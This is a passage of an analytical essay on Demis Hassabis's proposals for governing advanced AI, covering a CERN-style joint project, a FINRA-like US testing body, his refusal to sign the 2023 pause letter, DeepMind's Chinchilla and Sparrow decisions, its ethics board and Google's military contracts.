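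A model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $1 million to match four years later and $10,000 after eight. Inspectors who watch only the largest data centres might catch the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, but within a few years they would miss most of the people who could copy it. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because the cost of enriching uranium has not fallen that fast.

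Hassabis also told the newspaper that he could imagine 1,000 or even 10,000 tests that a model would pass to earn a safety "Kitemark", named after the British quality mark. He mentioned this almost in passing, but it is closer to what he proposed in 2026 than any of the three international bodies are.

### Two different CERNs

Hassabis is first known to have compared the body he wanted to CERN in October 2023, when he was talking about safety research. In later versions of the proposal, the body itself would finish building AGI. People use "CERN for AI" and "CERN for AGI" for both, which makes this large difference easy to miss.

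Hassabis described a joint effort for the final stage of AGI development before he called it a CERN for AI. On DeepMind's podcast in March 2022, he said that as AGI came closer it might be best to pause work on performance and analyse the systems in minute detail, perhaps proving mathematically where their limits lay. He wanted the world's best scientists to help and called the idea "Avengers assembled", after the superhero films. In a 2024 interview, he said a CERN for AI was still the best path for the final few years of the AGI project.

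Hassabis described the CERN proposal most fully at Davos in January 2026. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his remarks from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. In his description, the world's best minds would collaborate with philosophers, social scientists and economists in "an international CERN equivalent for AI" and "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way". He said this had always been his dream. The 2022 podcast supports the part about collaboration, but in October 2023 he publicly asked for something much smaller.

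A state or company that refused to join would do much more damage to a joint project to build AGI than to a CERN for AI safety. If China or one large American company stayed out of the safety body, that body would lose some money and talent and could not study the outsider's models, but it could still publish its methods for the outsider to use. A body meant to take the final steps to AGI needs its members to stop taking those steps separately. If an outsider carried on, the members would have slowed down for nothing, and the first AGI might come from whoever cared least about the risks.

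A body with most of the world's talent and computing power might stay ahead of any outsider, as supporters could argue, but it would then be in a race itself, with the same reasons to cut corners that Hassabis described at Asilomar. Offering states a share of the benefits is more promising. Ho and colleagues tentatively suggest that access to advanced AI could persuade states to accept international rules. However, a state that expects to win alone, whose participation the plan most needs, would find the offer less tempting.

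Ho and colleagues also mention a closer precedent than CERN, the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed after the Second World War to take charge of dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union would not accept the plan, and the authority was never created. CERN never faced this problem, because a country that stays out of particle physics does not threaten the members.

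In February 2025, after the United States and Britain refused to sign the communiqué of an AI summit in Paris, Hassabis said that rules for AI had to be international or nations would compete. He had no specific plan for getting them to cooperate, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. At Davos, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if every other large AI company were willing. He replied "I think so", but added that if one company, one nation or even the whole West stopped, "it's no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. He called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment".

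Wright remarked that this was easy to say, since nobody expected the other companies to agree. It's fair to say that Hassabis risked little by making the promise, but that does not show he was insincere. The more serious problem is that his plan depended on a condition he did not expect the world to meet soon, while he expected AGI within about five years.

### A standards body for the United States

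In a talk that the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, Hassabis worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for "smart regulation". In July he proposed a plan that could start without the rest of the world, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. In it he wrote that developers were in "an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and that progress was outpacing their understanding of the technology. He had signed the Asilomar principle on races nine years earlier.

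He wants the United States to create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers with the industry's money and under a federal regulator. It would work like this:

- The body sets a group of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever country it comes from and whether or not its developer lets people download it. Other models are exempt.
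- Developers at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
- Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the American market.
- If the danger becomes serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

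Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year, with a board made up mostly of independent experts. He had already briefed the Trump administration, other laboratories' leaders and European officials. A month earlier, the administration had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any settled procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. A predictable 30-day review would suit Google better than a sudden order, so his commercial interest and his concern about safety both favour the proposal.

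This plan is very different from the CERN proposal, which the essay does not mention. Companies would keep building AGI separately and in competition, and an outside body would test what they made. In 2023 he wanted to begin with an international scientific panel, but now one country would act first and, he hopes, prompt the others to agree on shared standards. The plan also addresses his 2015 objection that nobody knew what to regulate, because the body could change its tests every few months as the technology changed.

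It also works better with outsiders, because a foreign company that wants American customers would have a reason to submit its models even if its own government had agreed to nothing. The threat of a deployment ban would not sway a company that can do without those customers, and it is weak against models that anyone can download, since a ban would not remove the copies. Hassabis warned Axios that within 18 months dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open-source models that no government controls.

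The industry would pay for most of this, and the laboratories would at first help to design the tests they had to pass. Hassabis sees the problem and wants the body to develop its own secret tests in time. His plan does less about dangers that arise before release. A company could use an unreleased model internally for months, including to help build the next one, and the 30-day review would not apply. Yet he lists control of "recursively self-improving systems" among the problems ahead. Only the coordinated slowdown would deal with that, and he describes it in less detail than the rest of the plan. He does not explain who would order a slowdown, how long it could last or whether a laboratory could refuse.

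## Slowing down: release, publication, pauses and DeepMind's own conduct

Hassabis was asking other developers to voluntarily be more careful long before he proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown. The best-known example is his TIME interview, *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, published on 12 January 2023.

"I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he told the magazine, alluding to an old Facebook motto that encouraged engineers to release products first and fix them later. He thought AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could do deep damage to civilisation. He complained that some people in the field weren't thinking about this, and compared them to experimentalists, "many of whom don't realize they're holding dangerous material". He added that they were experimenting on the public.

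He also hinted that AI laboratories might have to stop publishing their findings openly. He said it was time to start thinking about "freeloaders" who read the research but contribute nothing, including nation states that he declined to name. This groups rival companies that read DeepMind's papers and publish none of their own, which are a commercial nuisance, with hostile states that do the same, which may be a danger. Both are reasons to publish less, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a laboratory had cut back for safety or for profit.

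*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), by the same interviewer, dates the conversation to November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT. Hassabis was therefore not complaining about a rival's sudden success, though he may still have had OpenAI in mind, since it was already more willing than DeepMind to let the public use its tools. Readers of the January 2023 article could easily have taken his warning as a reply to ChatGPT, which had gone viral in December and is discussed in the article before his advice. The article must also contain some material from after the interview, because it compares DeepMind's own chatbot with ChatGPT.

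Hassabis kept giving the same advice after ChatGPT's release. In Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023), published that March, he said developers should use the scientific method to understand their systems before releasing them. On 24 October he told an audience in Toronto that AI was too important for "the typical Silicon Valley thing of moving fast and breaking things", according to Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023). He said the field had come to look like the Wild West and that he missed the days when nobody talked about AI.

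### Chinchilla and Sparrow

DeepMind had recently faced two decisions of the kind Hassabis was talking about, and it was bold in one and cautious in the other.

In early 2022 DeepMind published a paper on a language model called Chinchilla. The researchers had found that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns) multiplied by the amount of text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, and DeepMind trained it on about four times as much text. Chinchilla therefore took about as much computing power to train as Gopher, but it performed better. Anyone who read the paper could train a more capable model for the same money.

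Hassabis told TIME that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing the paper would be unethical, because less scrupulous firms could use it to release more powerful systems without proper safeguards. DeepMind went ahead, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". That is a good reason only if those firms already knew. If only a few leading laboratories had worked out the result, publishing it informed everyone else. Hassabis could answer that others would soon have rediscovered it, so silence would have gained little time. That may be true, but he was himself asking competitors to allow a little more time.

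DeepMind was slower to release its chatbot, Sparrow. Hassabis said the company was considering a "private beta", a trial with a limited group of users, in 2023. It was holding Sparrow back to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing its sources. "It's right to be cautious on that front," he said. The delay put DeepMind at a disadvantage, because OpenAI meanwhile won the public's attention. It is the better evidence that Hassabis followed his own advice, although citing sources mainly protects users from false statements, a much smaller harm than damage to civilisation.

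DeepMind was stricter about releasing a chatbot, which it could take offline if the chatbot misbehaved, than about publishing the Chinchilla method, which it could not take back. In its defence, a chatbot reaches millions of people directly, whereas in 2022 only a few organisations could afford to train a model on Chinchilla's scale. But more organisations were bound to be able to afford it later, and they could still use the published method.

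### Whether DeepMind raced too

ChatGPT changed DeepMind's priorities within weeks. In February 2023, according to Fulterer (2023), *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said that the company was working on competing with it. In March he told Axios that "of course, you have to respond to the current dynamics", though he denied that fear had anything to do with Google's earlier restraint. In April Google merged its two AI laboratories, partly to move faster. Around then, according to *Book review*, Hassabis told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

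Critics can therefore charge him with urging others to slow down while he sped up. They are largely right on the facts, and he hardly disputes it. His best reply is that if a careful laboratory drops out of the race, the others carry on and it loses its say in how the industry tests and releases its systems. He could add that he asked others to understand a system before releasing it, not to stop work, and that a company can do this while still researching quickly.

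The trouble with this reply is that any developer can give it, as Suleyman did for Inflection. If they all act on it, they all race, which is the coordination problem Hassabis had described at Asilomar. DeepMind's conduct fits his belief that one laboratory cannot usefully slow down alone. But the same belief gave him little reason to expect his appeals for restraint to work on competitors under the same pressure.

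### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Hassabis did not sign it, although Public Policy Forum reported that he had. He later explained that he refused because "a six-month moratorium doesn't help".

Hassabis argued first that only the people who signed would stop, whereas a pause needs the whole world to take part, including China. This was a reasonable prediction, but the letter called for a pause that covered all the key developers, and for governments to impose one if the developers did not agree quickly. His own refusal also helped to make his prediction come true. By his account the field had only a few leading actors, who all knew one another, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic refused as well. If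 all three had signed, the pause would have bound most of the companies it was aimed at. To defend his objection, he would then have needed to show that Chinese laboratories could catch up within six months.

He also asked who would have monitored the pause, which is his strongest point. The letter called for a verifiable pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one.

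Finally, he argued that a pause could make things worse. In his thought experiment, developers stop for ten years while chips and data centres keep improving. When the pause ends, a programming prodigy in a garage has a home computer as powerful as a data centre. The world then depends on "random actors" instead of a few companies whose leaders know one another, and the race is even more frantic than before.

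The obvious objection is that the letter asked for six months and the thought experiment assumes ten years. The tenfold fall in training costs every two years that Ho and colleagues cite shows how much this matters. For a model that costs $100 million today:

| Length of pause | Cost of matching the model afterwards |
|---|---|
| 6 months | about $56 million |
| 2 years | $10 million |
| 10 years | $1,000 |

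Hassabis's prodigy is quite realistic over ten years. The figure probably overstates how far the cost would fall during a pause, since part of the fall comes from better training methods, and a pause would slow the research that produces them. After a six-month pause, however, the model would still cost tens of millions of dollars, and the field would still be limited to a few rich organisations.

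Hardware would improve with or without a pause, so the prodigy would get the same computer. The pause would only remove the lead that the big laboratories would otherwise have built by then. Hassabis presumably values that lead because it lets responsible developers find the dangers, and the defences, before everyone else has the technology. Someone who doubts that those developers are responsible will value it less.

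A kinder reading is that he meant a short pause would achieve nothing and a long one would do harm. The letter proposed a pause of "at least" six months, so it was fair to consider a longer one. But he did not discuss anything in between, such as a year spent on agreed safety tests. His refusal doesn't suggest that he thought the danger was slight, since he signed the extinction statement two months later. Eliezer Yudkowsky also refused to sign the pause letter, because he thought its proposal was far too weak.

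### Pausing near AGI

A year before the letter, Hassabis had sounded much more open to a pause. On DeepMind's podcast in March 2022, the presenter, Hannah Fry, asked him whether the company had a responsibility to stop at any point. "Potentially," he said. He was thinking of a pause to analyse AI systems in a "gray zone" shortly before AGI. He suggested some signs that this zone had been reached, such as an AI having a truly original idea, producing a new scientific theory that held up, or choosing a problem for itself. He had told the mathematician Terence Tao that this analysis would be more pressing than Tao's own research.

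The two positions are compatible if the systems of 2023 fell short of the grey zone, as Hassabis seems to have thought. On the podcast he said AGI was perhaps a decade or two away, and in March 2023 he told Axios that chatbots were still "somewhat toy demonstrations" without planning, reasoning or memory. But when he explained why he refused to sign, he did not say that it was too early for a pause. His stated reasons apply with more force to a pause near AGI, when a developer would gain more by cheating and cheaper hardware would let more people continue the work. He needed to explain who would monitor that later pause if nobody could monitor one in 2023.

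He later told WIRED's Steven Levy that AI systems did not warrant a pause in development, according to Windows Central. By January 2026 he would support a pause if the whole world took part. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Hassabis wrote on X that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). This is closer to his comments on the podcast than to those about the letter, as one would expect from someone who by then thought AGI was only a few years off.

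Some readers of *DeepMind* (2022), a forum post that collected excerpts from the podcast series, were also sceptical of Hassabis's answer. One asked how he could know that his signs would appear long enough before AGI to leave time for a pause, and why the best mathematicians should wait until then to start. Another doubted that DeepMind could stop even if it wanted to, because they expected Google to ignore any safety committee once enough money was at stake. This reader recalled that Facebook had promised WhatsApp's founders never to put adverts in the app, which now has them. The commenter had no inside knowledge of DeepMind's contract, but what is publicly known about DeepMind's efforts to limit Google's control gives the worry some support.

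### The ethics board

Press reports said that Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, and Hassabis has confirmed something close to this. He told TIME that he had turned down a larger offer from Facebook, partly because Google was "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines as a condition of the sale. Suleyman was the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board, according to *Book review*.

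By 2015 people outside the company were questioning why the ethics board from the acquisition was secret, and Google did not tell them who sat on it. DeepMind meanwhile sought stronger protection, negotiating for years with Alphabet, Google's parent company, over an independent legal structure that would keep any single corporation from controlling its AI. Alphabet ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported. Speaking to TIME, Hassabis did not deny that DeepMind had tried, but he played down any suggestion that the existing arrangement worried him. Asked whether the ethics board existed, he said he could not confirm or deny it because it was "all confidential", and added that DeepMind's ethics structure had "evolved" since the acquisition.

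DeepMind did describe its Institutional Review Committee in public. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, chaired it, and its members came from across the company. They referred any disagreement to DeepMind's executives, who made the final decision. Such a committee can catch mistakes and make researchers think about misuse, as it apparently did over Chinchilla, but it could not overrule Hassabis, let alone Google. When TIME asked what would happen if DeepMind's leaders disagreed with Alphabet's, or if someone crossed the red lines, Ibrahim replied, "We haven't had that issue yet."

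Confidential terms are normal in an acquisition, and a secret board might have restrained Google on occasion, but outsiders cannot know whether it did, so they cannot count it in DeepMind's favour. The failed talks are more informative. DeepMind's leaders would hardly have spent years negotiating for legal independence if they had thought the ethics board was protection enough, although they may also have wanted independence for ordinary business reasons. Their attempt suggests that their concern was genuine, but Alphabet had the final say, since it could end the talks.

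### Weapons and surveillance

DeepMind's published red lines prohibited using its technology for weapons or surveillance. TIME noted in 2023 that neither DeepMind nor its parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed what legal power DeepMind had to make Alphabet follow them. In 2018, Google had also publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the company's blog post about the new principles.

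By then, according to Perrigo, Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel. Perrigo asked Hassabis that April whether he had compromised for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," he answered. He said the world had become much more dangerous and that the victory of democratic values could no longer be taken for granted. He added that working with governments helped the company work with regulated industries such as banking and health care, and that open-source models were now nearly as good as the best private ones, so anyone could already use AI for anything. He said Google planned to concentrate its specially built systems on fields such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a "moral duty" to help.

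The first of these reasons deserves the most weight. Someone who promised in 2014 to keep AI away from armies could sincerely conclude, after a decade of worsening international relations, that democracies needed it. The argument about open-source models resembles his argument for publishing Chinchilla, which was that others had the knowledge anyway. It has a similar flaw. If armies can get nearly the same thing elsewhere, Google's refusal would hinder them less, but that does not oblige Google to sell.

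Hassabis also insisted that "Nothing's changed about our principles", because the company had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. This is hard to accept, because the old pledge excluded weapons regardless of their benefits, and an employee or journalist could check whether Google was keeping it. Under the new principles, Google weighs the benefits and risks itself, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it has done so honestly.

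On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on the use of AI on classified military networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Secrecy makes such work even harder for outsiders to check. Sen mentions "a bruising internal fight over defense contracts" in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026). Alex Turner, a researcher who had campaigned inside the company against the Pentagon deal, left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he writes that Hassabis was still insisting the principles "haven't changed". In October the research engineer Sofia Liguori also resigned, in protest against the company's current military contracts rather than a future AI catastrophe, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).
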